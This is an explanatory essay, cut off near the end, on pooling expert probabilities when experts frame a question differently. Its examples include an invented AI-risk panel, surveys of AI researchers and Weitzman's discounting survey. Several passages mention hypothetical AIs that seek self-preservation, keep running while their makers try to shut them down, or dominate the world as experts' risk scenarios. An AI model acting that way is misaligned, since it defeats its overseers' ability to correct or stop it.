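# Combining expert judgments when experts disagree about the question

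## What does it mean for experts to disagree about the question?

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining experts' judgments about something uncertain, usually as probabilities. Governments and companies use it where data are scarce, for instance on the toxicity of a chemical, sea-level rise or the dangers of a new technology. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975) called the same activity probability encoding and described it as "extracting and quantifying individual judgment about uncertain quantities". The organizers usually consult several experts, who together know more than one, and then combine their answers. According to *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis* (Clemen and Winkler, 1999), the combined result ideally summarizes current expert opinion on the uncertainty.

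That ideal assumes the experts gave opinions about the same uncertainty, but sometimes they did not. Each expert judges a risk within a frame, which is the set of outcomes, causes and values they consider. Experts have a framing disagreement when they disagree about which events, causes or values a question concerns, rather than about how probable an agreed event is.

In an invented example, a government office asks three experts, "How likely is serious harm from AI by 2040?" A security specialist thinks of an attack in which someone uses AI to kill a great many people, and answers 10%. A labor economist thinks of mass unemployment and answers 40%. An AI safety researcher thinks of humans losing control of advanced AI systems and answers 5%. The office reports the mean, 18.3%.

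### Probabilities, events and coherence

A probability like the specialist's 10% is a degree of belief, a measure of how strongly she expects the attack. It cannot be a frequency she has counted, because 2040 will come only once. One way to interpret the number is through betting. She would consider $10 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the attack happens and nothing otherwise.

Experts assign degrees of belief to events. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014), a survey of methods for combining probabilities, defines an event as a set of possible worlds and the agenda as the list of events under consideration. For the AI panel, we can describe a possible world only by whether each of the three harms happens by 2040, which gives eight worlds, from "none of them" to "all three". These worlds form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them must be the case. The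 three harms do not form a partition, since two might happen together or none might happen. "Mass unemployment" is the set of four worlds in which it happens, and "at least one of the three" is a set of seven. The eight worlds yield 256 events, counting the impossible one and the certain one, and each expert gave a probability for one of these events.

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. An event that is certain has probability 1, and if two events can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. So a broader event can never be less probable than a narrower event inside it.

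The mean of 18.3% is the expected share of the three harms that will occur. Someone who accepted all three answers would expect 0.55 harms, and 0.55 divided by three is 18.3%. It is not the probability of the attack, the unemployment or the loss of control, which each have their own number. It is also not the probability of "at least one of the three", which must be at least 40% for anyone who accepts the economist's answer, or of "all three", which can be at most 5%, the probability of the least likely harm. The mean would fall if a fourth expert joined the panel with an unlikely fourth harm in mind, although the world would be no safer.

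Treating 18.3% as the chance of serious harm, understood as any of the three, can also cost money. Suppose the office pays $40, a fair price by the economist's estimate, for a ticket worth $100 if mass unemployment occurs. It also sells, for $18.30, a ticket worth $100 if any of the three harms occurs. If mass unemployment occurs, the payouts cancel and the office loses $21.70. It loses the same amount if no harm occurs, and $121.70 if an attack or a loss of control occurs without mass unemployment. Incoherent probabilities always permit such a set of bets, on which their holder loses whatever happens.

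### Four kinds of disagreement

In the simplest kind of disagreement, experts assign different probabilities to the same event. Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which three epidemiologists consider whether the world will have eradicated polio by 2030. Anya is 20% sure that it will, Bon 60% and Carys 70%. They may weigh the fall in vaccination rates differently or have different information, but they don't disagree about the framing, because the same outcome would settle the question for all three.

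In the AI panel, the members use the same words for different events. Their answers range from 5% to 40%, but they would have given the same answers if all three held exactly the same beliefs: 10% for the attack, 40% for unemployment, and 5% for loss of control. So the spread of the answers is no evidence that the members disagree about the future. They may also disagree about it. The economist might think the attack far less likely than the specialist does, but nobody asked the economist about the attack. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), describes a dispute as verbal when the parties agree on the relevant facts and differ only about the language for them. He regards most such disputes, in which nothing of substance depends on the word, as obstacles to move past. Something similar can happen in actual elicitations. In an elicitation on the health risks of two flame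 retardants, experts defined "policy action" differently, and *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* acknowledges that this could have influenced their answers to one of the questionnaires.

Experts can also divide the outcomes differently, or reason with different causal variables, even when they are interested in the same thing. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two climate scientists who study sea level over the next ten years. Xia assigns probabilities to a rise of less than 1 cm and a rise of 1 to 2 cm, while Yoaav assigns them to a rise of 1 to 2 cm and a rise of more than 2 cm. Only the middle category appears on both lists, though neither scientist has misunderstood a word. Dietrich and List describe a climate panel that reasons about causal variables. Each possible world specifies whether greenhouse gas concentrations pass a threshold, whether there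 is a causal law by which concentrations above the threshold make Arctic summers ice-free, and whether the summers are ice-free. Seven of the eight combinations are possible, since high concentrations and the law together rule out surviving summer ice. An expert who never considers the law as a separate uncertainty distinguishes only four worlds. Such an expert can still state a probability for ice-free summers, but cannot represent a colleague's doubts about the mechanism.

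The fourth kind of disagreement is about values. Two economists might both expect that AI will do a third of today's jobs by 2040 and that the people displaced will live comfortably on public payments. One calls this serious harm, because work gives people standing and purpose, while the other calls it a success. They could agree on every measurable feature of the year 2040 and still give opposite answers to the office's question. Defining "serious harm" would get them to answer the same question, but it would mean adopting one economist's values, or somebody else's.

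Real disputes mix these kinds of disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down arguments about AI risk from a long-running interview podcast into definitions, facts, forecasts, causal beliefs and evaluations. In one comparison, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs but disagree on two causal points and two points of value. The mix matters because different kinds of disagreement need different remedies. According to the paper, translation can resolve a difference in definitions, data can resolve a difference about facts, and critical tests can decide between beliefs. More information is unlikely to settle a difference in values, which may call for bargaining instead. An office that sees only the figures 10%, 40% and 5% cannot tell which remedy to try.

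Framing disagreement differs from the framing effect that psychologists study, despite the similar names. The framing effect occurs when people respond differently to two descriptions of the same event. For example, people often react differently to hearing that 90% of patients survive an operation than to hearing that 10% die from it. An organizer can check for this effect by wording the question both ways and comparing the answers. The members of the AI panel, however, are using the same description for three different events. If asked for the probability of "avoiding serious harm" instead, they would presumably answer 90%, 60% and 95%, and those numbers would still refer to different events.

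### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts have a test for whether a question specifies one event. A question passes if a clairvoyant with access to every future newspaper and every instrument reading, but no judgment of her own, could answer it without first asking what it means. Howard (1988), in *Decision Analysis*, calls this the clarity test and writes that it "makes sure we know what we are talking about".

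The clairvoyant could not answer the office's question as written. Suppose she sees that unemployment in the United States reaches 14% in 2039, and that economists attribute about half of the rise to AI and the rest to a trade war. To say whether serious harm from AI occurred by 2040, she would have to ask what counts as serious, where, for how long, and how much of a harm AI must cause before it is harm "from AI". The economist's phrase, "mass unemployment", is also too vague for her to judge. The European Food Safety Authority addresses many of these gaps in guidance quoted in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*. It advises that a question for experts should specify the region or the period, define the units, and ask for a quantity that is observable in principle.

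"Will the official annual unemployment rate in the United States exceed 12% in any year before 2040?" comes close to passing the test, but it no longer mentions AI, and it doesn't cover attacks or loss of control. The test removes ambiguity about an event without ensuring that it is the event an expert, or the office, was worried about. Two people who understand the question perfectly may still disagree about whether a rate of 12% would be a serious harm.

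### Two ways to combine probabilities

Suppose the experts do have the same event in mind. Two formulas dominate the literature on combining their probabilities. Let P₁, …, Pₙ be the probabilities of the n experts, and let w₁, …, wₙ be the experts' weights, which are nonnegative and sum to 1.

The linear pool is the weighted average. For any event A,

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A).

The logarithmic pool, which Elkin and Pettigrew call geometric, is a weighted geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one. It starts from a partition. For each category S of the partition,

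P(S) = P₁(S)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(S)^wₙ ÷ K,

where K is the sum of these same products over all the categories. The probability of a broader event is then the sum over the categories that it contains.

With equal weights, the linear pool for polio is (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.7) ÷ 3 = 0.5. If Carys works on other diseases and so gets a weight of one fifth, with two fifths each for Anya and Bon, the result is 0.46. For the logarithmic pool with equal weights, the geometric mean for "eradicated" is the cube root of 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7, about 0.438. For "not eradicated" it is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3, about 0.458. These add up to 0.896, so the pooled probability of "eradicated" is 0.438 ÷ 0.896, about 0.49.

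The choice between linear and logarithmic pooling hardly matters here, but it matters a good deal when one expert is close to certain. With equal weights, the linear pool of 1% and 50% is 25.5%, while the logarithmic pool is about 9%. If any expert with positive weight answers zero, the logarithmic pool is also zero. The logarithmic result, unlike the linear one, can also depend on how one divides up the outcomes.

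In a linear pool, the combined probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Dietrich and List report that, when there are more than two possible worlds, linear pools are the only ones that have this property and also respect unanimity, meaning that if all the experts hold the same opinions, the group holds them too. The property is convenient because an organizer can work through a list one event at a time, using only the experts' probabilities for each. It is risky for the AI panel because she could combine 10%, 40% and 5% even if the experts were answering different questions.

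Weighting the experts differently for each event, so that the economist counts most on unemployment and the specialist most on attacks, does not repair the panel's average. Dietrich and List find that when weights vary from event to event, the combined numbers can break the addition rule, making the group incoherent even though every member is coherent. Weights also reflect how far to trust an expert's answer to a question, and the economist's 40% does not answer a question about attacks, so giving it less weight does not solve the problem.

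Changing the formula does not help either. The logarithmic pool of the three answers, on the partition "serious harm" and "no serious harm", is 13.6%, and there is no more reason to think this is the chance of anything the members had in mind than there was for 18.3%. Both formulas use the same letter, A or S, in every expert's term, so both assume that the experts are judging the same event. Elkin and Pettigrew include this condition in their definition of the linear pool, which requires the experts' probabilities to be "defined on the same agenda", and they drop it only in a late chapter on relaxing idealized assumptions. Anya, Bon and Carys are invented experts who meet the condition by construction. With a real panel, somebody has to check whether the experts mean the same event. The three percentages alone cannot show this, since experts who did mean the same event could have given the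 same ones.

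## How can one tell that experts are answering different questions?

The most direct way to find out what experts' numbers refer to is to read their reasons. An expert who explains a probability usually has to describe the event, or at least how it would come about. If nobody recorded the reasons, an organizer can check how the answers vary with the experts' other beliefs or with the wording of the question, or ask the experts what they have in mind.

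### Comparing the experts' reasons

Koçak and colleagues tried to find where two people's arguments diverge, using episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models independently summarized what each guest said about AI risk and extracted the guest's conclusions and supporting premises. A third model compared the two versions and produced a final version. This process yielded 1,943 conclusions, most with four to seven premises.

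The models sorted the premises into five types:

- Definitions, about what a term covers. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, held that true connection requires being deeply seen and understood.
- Current facts, about what is or has been the case. Kuyda mentioned that young people report more loneliness than earlier generations did.
- Forecasts, about what will happen. Sam Altman expected AI to create new jobs that are hard to imagine today.
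- Causes, about what leads to what. Ray Dalio argued that automation produces gaps in wealth and opportunity.
- Values, about what is good or bad. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman preferred real human interaction to interaction with AI.

The models also supplied unstated premises that a speaker's argument needed. Speakers left about 40% of their definitions and 43% of their values unstated, compared with 9% of current facts and 5% of forecasts. A written rationale may therefore omit the premises behind a framing disagreement, and an organizer will often have to ask for them.

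Before comparing premises, the researchers checked whether two conclusions conflicted. They paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and used the models to judge whether the same person could hold both. If so, they did not count the pair as a disagreement. For example, some guests argued that robots can look after old people when there are too few young caregivers, and another argued that automation in shops and restaurants removes everyday human contact. The first argument is optimistic about AI and human relationships and the second is pessimistic, but someone could easily believe both.

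On existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, 82.0% of 9,182 pairs contradicted each other. On employment, 36.9% of 2,358 pairs did, and on human relationships, 25.7% of 1,030. About three quarters of the apparent clashes over relationships were therefore compatible. Some of these pairs differed only in emphasis, but in others the optimist and the pessimist were talking about different things, like the members of the AI panel.

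An organizer can apply the same test by hand by comparing two experts' conclusions. The AI panel's three answers do not conflict, because one person could believe all of them. If the economist had instead given the attack itself a probability of 40%, nobody could consistently accept both the economist's answer and the specialist's.

### Finding the root of a disagreement

For the pairs that conflicted, the models searched for divergences, meaning incompatible claims about the same proposition, one from each argument. A divergence is derivative if it would disappear once the speakers settled another one, and a root otherwise.

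One comparison was between Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who considers its catastrophic risks overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can control a superintelligence in the long run. The models found seven divergences, of which three were roots. One root was a forecast of whether superintelligence will emerge gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. Four other divergences depended on it, including whether making AI systems better also makes them safer. The other two roots were whether well-behaved AIs could counter rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures against new technologies applies to failures that allow no second chance. A panel with limited time would do best to discuss the three roots.

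The table shows the types of roots the models found in each debate. The first number is the type's share of all roots. The second is that share minus the share one would expect if divergences followed the mix of premises in the arguments, in percentage points. The range is a 95% confidence interval for that difference.

| Type of root | Existential risk | Employment | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
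| Cause | 40.1% (+11.5; 6.4 to 16.9) | 37.8% (+8.7; 0.4 to 17.3) | 42.3% (+18.3; 3.3 to 33.5) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (+15.0; 11.1 to 19.0) | 47.8% (+28.8; 18.4 to 40.2) | 10.7% (−1.4; −7.9 to 7.0) |
| Current fact | 19.0% (−19.6; −23.5 to −15.6) | 7.5% (−26.3; −32.8 to −21.1) | 6.9% (−27.3; −32.6 to −21.4) |
| Value | 11.1% (−5.4; −7.9 to −2.7) | 6.7% (−9.0; −12.5 to −4.9) | 29.6% (+4.0; −8.8 to 17.2) |
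| Definition | 4.0% (−1.5; −3.9 to 1.5) | 0.2% (−2.2; −4.0 to −0.7) | 10.4% (+6.4; −1.1 to 16.7) |

The difference is not statistically significant where the interval includes zero, as it does for definitions in the existential risk debate and for forecasts, values and definitions in the relationships debate. Values and definitions have their largest shares in the relationships debate, which fits the idea that people there disagree about what counts as genuine connection. But that debate contained only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, so the excess over the expected shares could be due to chance.

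The proportion of pairs that truly conflict is better evidence about framing than the share of definitional roots, because the analysis of roots covers only pairs whose conclusions contradict each other. The earlier test had removed most of the pairs who were talking about different things. In the employment debate, it removed 1,489 of the 2,358 pairs. The small shares for definitions therefore don't show that framing disagreement is rare.

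The test may also miss some framing disagreements, which are then classified as another kind. LeCun concluded that the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy concluded, in part, that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee. Someone could accept both claims, as most people do about air travel. The two men seem to expect different things of "control", yet the models classified none of their seven divergences as definitional.

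The results also call for caution because the guests of one podcast are not a representative sample of experts, and its host favors technical topics. Language models did nearly all the coding, and the contradiction test was harder for them in the debates where framing mattered most. All three models agreed on 86.4% of the pairs about existential risk, but on only 75.7% of those about employment and 73.1% of those about relationships. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they worked from model-written summaries and did not review the later judgments about contradictions and roots.

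The procedure also compares what people said in public, which may not be what led them to their opinions. Most of the paired speakers never debated each other, and a few minutes of clarification might have removed some divergences and revealed new ones. Some pairs may match a remark from 2018 with one from 2026, and their forecasts may differ only because of what happened in between. Still, Koçak and colleagues point out that the Forecasting Research Institute, after organizing months of direct debate, also traced disagreement about AI risk mainly to forecasts and causal beliefs, not values.

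### Looking for patterns in the answers

Surveys rarely collect whole arguments, but they can show which beliefs experts tend to hold together. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and estimated the response rate at about 10%.

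Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements. Those who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks and that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field calls the first outlook "AI as controllable tool" and the second "AI as uncontrollable agent".

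Such outlooks could easily lead to framing disagreement. When asked about an AI catastrophe, someone who sees AI as a tool might think of people misusing it, while someone who sees it as an agent might think of the system itself causing harm. A few written comments in the survey suggest this. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one respondent named the belief that it comes from rogue AI instead of "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". Another thought the most pressing risk was unethical corporations, not evil AI.

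The correlations are weaker evidence than these comments. Field inferred the two clusters from correlations between pairs of answers, but the same correlations would appear if experts were spread evenly from unworried to very worried. The clusters also overlap. In the survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both, although the statements belong to opposite clusters.

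Field found that people who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to consider the risks overstated. The term means that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Field suggests that some skeptics may be unfamiliar with safety research rather than opposed to its premises. But the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers, and it could equally arise because people who see little danger don't read about it. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers through a single AI safety fellowship, whose members presumably know the vocabulary and worry about the risk, so the recruitment could have produced part of the correlation. When Field gave randomly chosen respondents different short texts about AI, their opinions did not change significantly, though reading a short text is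 a weak test of the effect of years of reading.

The survey had a 10% response rate, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer, so it cannot show how many experts hold each outlook. It also cannot show that two particular experts mean different events, but it can suggest questions to ask them, such as whether the catastrophe they have in mind requires an AI with goals of its own.

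### Changing the wording

An organizer can also give randomly chosen groups of experts different versions of a question. Since the groups should otherwise be alike, a large difference between their answers must come from the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that made such a comparison. Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

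These forecasts are outdated because they precede three years of rapid progress in AI, but the gap between the two dates is still informative. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The second event should therefore come at about the same time as the first, or earlier. Yet the gap was more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys as well.

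Respondents may have understood the two phrases in the same way but reacted to them differently, which would be a framing effect. Or they may have pictured different events. "Full automation of labor" might suggest a world in which nobody works, even though both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a later review of the field, describes full automation of labor in roughly that way, as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

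The two questions also differed in other ways. Only the one about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who received the one about occupations began by considering truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to become automatable. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap.

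Answers can vary a lot even when the event is the same. When asked about high-level machine intelligence, some respondents gave the number of years until they would expect a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of it, while others gave the probability for fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. Different answers to two versions of a question therefore don't prove that people have different events in mind. To find out, somebody has to ask them what they think the question means. AI Impacts researchers, who lead the surveys, had test respondents talk aloud about this, according to the organization's *FAQ*. A panel organizer can do the same with two or three experts before sending out a questionnaire.

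More recent forecasts use yet another event. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for the year was 2050.

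This 2050 date is not directly comparable with the earlier 2047 date, so their closeness doesn't show that experts have hardly changed their minds. The new definition is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost more than people. But the 2050 date assumes that the panelists will come to agree. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at only 40%, half of 80%. A footnote to the same article describes the event as AI exceeding "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

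Misunderstandings can also arise after the experts have answered. In an earlier LEAP survey, panelists estimated what share of the panel would say that the world in 2030 most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% probability of the scenario. It later restored the original wording, according to comments under *Introducing LEAP*. The writer titotal analyzed the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The two quantities can differ widely. A panelist certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would answer 23% while being sure that most of the panel would reject it.

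### Asking what the experts have in mind

A panel can learn a lot from a question that assumes the harm has happened. In August 2020, 75 of 135 invited researchers from AI safety and governance organizations answered such a question in a survey published in 2021. They had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide 100% among six explanations: a single hostile AI that quickly becomes able to dominate the world, many AIs that seek influence and then fail catastrophically, AIs that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about, a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and "other scenarios".

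The median answers were close together, from 10% to 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for the rest, but individual answers varied widely. Nearly two thirds of the researchers gave at least three scenarios 10% or less, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one researcher. Someone who saw only the medians would have thought that the typical researcher considered all the scenarios about equally likely. The results are also no longer current, and the researchers had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

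The survey mostly measured disagreement about probabilities, since everyone was asked to assume an existential catastrophe. When a panel's question leaves the harm undefined, the organizer needs to ask each member two questions. The first might be, "Suppose you learn in 2041 that serious harm from AI occurred by 2040. What probably happened?" The second is whether each of the other members' scenarios would count as serious harm. If the security specialist says that an attack probably happened, but that mass unemployment would count too, she may share the economist's definition and merely think unemployment less likely. If she says that unemployment would not count, she and the economist are answering different questions. The list of scenarios should leave room for additions, since "other scenarios" had the highest median in the 2020 survey.

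### Banning the disputed word

Chalmers's paper on verbal disputes contains a test that works well in a meeting. The participants stop using the disputed word and try to state their disagreement without it. If they find a sentence they still disagree about, and that disagreement was part of the original dispute, the dispute was not merely verbal. If they can't find one, it probably was.

Suppose the AI panel turns to loss of control. The safety researcher puts the probability at 5% by 2040, and a software engineer who has joined the panel says 60%. The chair bans the word "control" and easy substitutes such as "takeover", and asks them to describe what they expect to see. The researcher describes AI systems that keep running for at least a year while the companies that made them try to shut them down. The engineer describes a national tax office that could not go back to working without AI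 within a month, because nobody there remembers how. The chair then asks both for the probability of each event.

If both say 5% for the first and 60% for the second, they agree about both events, and the gap of 55 points came from reading the phrase differently. If the researcher says only 20% for the tax office, they still disagree about how dependent institutions will become on AI, and the panel can discuss the evidence for that. The test is also useful when experts seem to agree, because two experts who both said 5% for "loss of control" may have meant these two different events.

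The experts might agree on the probability of each event and still argue about which one should be called "loss of control". The chair can then ask what depends on the name. If a law required companies to report any "loss of control", the name would matter a great deal, but the experts could discuss which of the two events companies should have to report without using the name.

A dispute can also be partly verbal. LeCun could agree with Yampolskiy that nobody can guarantee the safety of a self-modifying system forever, and still believe that people will be able to correct serious failures in time. If they couldn't use the word "control", they might quickly settle the argument about guarantees, but they would presumably still disagree about whether people could correct a serious failure in time.

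The new descriptions may also contain unclear phrases, such as "trying to shut them down", so the chair may have to repeat the exercise until the descriptions pass the clairvoyance test. Chalmers allows for an exception, since some words may be so basic that people cannot restate even a real disagreement without them. The moral "ought" may be one. A panel could run into this with "serious harm" if its members agree about everything that will happen but not about how bad it is. "Loss of control" should cause less trouble, since people can describe what the machines would do and what their operators could still do about it.

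## What goes wrong when answers to different questions are averaged?

An organizer who skips these checks can still average the answers, and the result may look reasonable. Economists have closely examined one such average, from Martin Weitzman's *Gamma Discounting* (2001). Weitzman, an economist, emailed colleagues with doctorates and asked which "real interest rate" they thought "should be used" to weigh the costs and benefits of projects against climate change. He combined the 2,160 answers, which ranged from −3% to +27%, into a schedule of rates that influenced government policy. But the economists may have been answering different questions, and the right way to combine their answers depends on which question they had in mind.

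### How discounting works

Governments pay for climate projects now, while most of the benefits arrive decades or centuries later. To compare the two, economists convert a future amount into its present value, the amount today that they consider equally valuable. At a discount rate of 4% a year, $104 next year counts as much as $100 today. A "real" rate is the rate after subtracting inflation.

At a rate r, the present value of an amount that arrives in H years is that amount times the discount factor, e^(−rH), where e is about 2.718. Over long periods, small differences in the rate have large effects. Preventing $1 million of damage in 100 years is worth about $368,000 today at 1%, $18,300 at 4% and $912 at 7%. A government that uses 1% should therefore be willing to pay about 400 times as much to prevent the damage as one that uses 7%.

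### Averaging the discount factors

Weitzman did not average the rates. He averaged the discount factors, and then worked out which single rate would produce that average. If the n respondents answer r₁, …, rₙ, the combined rate R(H) for a horizon of H years satisfies

e^(−R(H)·H) = (e^(−r₁H) + … + e^(−rₙH)) ÷ n.

Suppose there are only two answers, 1% and 7%. For damage of $1 million in 100 years, the two present values are $368,000 and $912, which average about $184,000. The single rate that gives this value is 1.7%, far below 4%, the mean of the two answers. *Positively gamma discounting* (Freeman and Groom, 2014) uses this example and gives combined rates of 4.0% for one year, 2.8% for 30 years, 1.7% for 100 years and 1.2% for 400 years.

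The rate falls because the discount factor at 7% soon shrinks to almost nothing. After that, the average is about half the factor at 1%, and over several centuries halving the factor makes little difference to the yearly rate, so the combined rate approaches 1%. It declines even though both economists believe the rate is constant, and it declines faster when they disagree more. With answers of 3% and 5%, which have the same mean, the combined rate is still 3.2% at 400 years.

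In the very long run, the combined rate approaches the lowest answer anyone gave. In Weitzman's survey that was −3%, a rate at which future damage counts for more than present damage. If just one of the 2,160 respondents gave that answer, the formula would value $1 of damage in 400 years at more than $75 today. Weitzman avoided this by replacing the actual answers with a smooth curve of similar shape, the gamma distribution, which has no negative values. The combined rate is then

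R(H) = (α ÷ H) × ln(1 + H ÷ β),

where α and β describe the shape of the curve. Freeman and Groom fitted the curve to the positive answers, with α = 2.54 and β = 63.08, and obtained 4.00% for one year, 3.29% for 30 years, 2.41% for 100 years and 1.27% for 400 years.

### A judgment or a forecast?

Freeman and Groom point out that economists could have read Weitzman's question in two ways. Some may have taken "interest rate" to mean a market rate, reasoned that a climate project should earn at least as much as a safe investment, and answered with a forecast of what safe investments will earn. Others may have thought about what people owe to future generations, because the question mentioned climate change, and answered with an ethical judgment.

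Both approaches had prominent supporters. Nicholas Stern, who led a 2007 review of climate economics, used a central rate of 1.4%, derived from ethical premises, while William Nordhaus used 4.5%, based on market returns. Weitzman did not ask his respondents which approach they took, and some may have mixed the two. The text around his question invited them to go by "gut feeling".

Suppose the answers of 1% and 7% are ethical judgments, and Weitzman asks 2,000 more economists, of whom half say 1% and half say 7%. He now knows more precisely how the profession is split, but it is as split as before. If the answers are forecasts, they all predict the same future interest rate, and everyone will eventually be able to see which came closest. If the forecasters' errors are independent and not biased in one direction, they mostly cancel out. Two thousand forecasts with a mean of 4% would then be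 strong evidence that the true rate will be close to 4%, and that everyone who said 1% or 7% was wrong.

The same contrast shows up in the mathematics. Let r̄ be the mean answer and σ the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the mean. If the answers are ethical judgments, and the planner accepts Weitzman's averaging of discount factors, the combined rate for short horizons is approximately

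R(H) ≈ r̄ − ½σ²H.

If they are independent, unbiased forecasts, Freeman and Groom derive

R(H) = r̄ − ½σ²H ÷ n.

The number of respondents, n, appears only in the formula for forecasts. A planner who wants to represent everyone's ethics must account for the whole spread of views, which σ measures. A planner who wants to know the future interest rate cares only about how far the mean forecast might be from the truth, which is measured by the standard error, σ ÷ √n, and shrinks as more experts answer. The rate still falls a little with time, because the planner remains slightly unsure of the true rate and has to average over the possibilities.

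Weitzman's answers had a mean of 3.96% and a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points, according to *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018), which reports a later survey on the same subject. If the 2,160 answers were independent forecasts, the standard error would be 0.06 points, and the discount rate for 400 years would be less than 0.01 points below the mean, which is practically no decline.

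A panel on AI could run into the same ambiguity. Suppose a government asks, "What chance of an AI catastrophe should we plan for?" One member might give a forecast, while another might give a higher figure than she expects because she thinks being caught unprepared would be unforgivable. Adding forty members could make the combined forecast more accurate, but it could not show how cautious the government should be.

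### How much the reading matters

Economists read the same papers and look at the same markets, so their forecasts are not really independent. Freeman and Groom therefore replaced n with a smaller number, the effective number of independent experts. They could not estimate it from Weitzman's survey, so they tried values from 1,000 down to 12. A value of 12 means more than 2,000 economists provide no more information than 12 economists with unrelated errors would.

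Even with that pessimistic assumption, the 400-year rate depends heavily on whether the answers are ethical judgments or forecasts. It is 32% of the short-term rate, or about 1.3%, for ethical judgments and 72%, or about 2.9%, for forecasts. The table shows how this difference affects the present value of several long-term costs and benefits.

| Cost or benefit | Ethical judgments | Forecasts (12 effective experts) | Ratio |
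|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from one more ton of carbon | $15.93 | $5.35 | 3.0 |
| Dismantling old British nuclear plants | £44.97 billion | £37.56 billion | 1.2 |
| The same work, 50 years later | £13.41 billion | £4.88 billion | 2.7 |
| Benefits of a London–Birmingham rail line | £21.01 billion | £12.86 billion | 1.6 |

The first row shows the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the harm from a small additional emission, which governments use to decide how much to spend on reducing emissions. The dollar amounts are out of date because they rely on damage estimates from 2003. The ratio is the important result because the same 2,160 answers support two values that differ threefold, and nothing in the answers shows which is right.

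Freeman and Groom wrote in Times Higher Education that, as a rule of thumb, a government should value a project at roughly the average of experts' valuations if the experts differ in their forecasts, but close to the highest valuation if they differ in their ethics.

The advice about ethics is more controversial than the advice about forecasts. Freeman and Groom say that one can defend averaging discount factors as a way to combine ethical views, for instance by imagining a market in which patient and impatient people trade, but that the method remains contentious. Majority voting would instead favor the median answer, which was 3% in Weitzman's survey, and that rate would not decline over time. Gollier (2016), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, objects that no social preference within standard discounted expected utility theory supports Weitzman's rule in general.

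The choice between the mean and the median can matter as much as the choice between the two readings. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, estimated the preferences of 79,273 people in 76 countries and calculated a social cost of carbon for each person. They say they used the standard deviation rather than the standard error because their data are about preferences. The mean was $31 per ton of carbon and the median was $7. A few very patient people pull the mean up, so adopting it gives them a great deal of influence. That may be fair, since they care most about the distant future, but choosing the mean is a decision about whose values should count, not a way to find the correct rate.

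### Asking about each part separately

Drupp and colleagues, who include Freeman and Groom, tried to remove the ambiguity by splitting up the question. In 2014 they contacted 627 researchers who had published on discounting in leading economics journals, and 185 of them gave numbers. The questions drew on the Ramsey rule, a common formula for the discount rate:

discount rate = δ + η × g.

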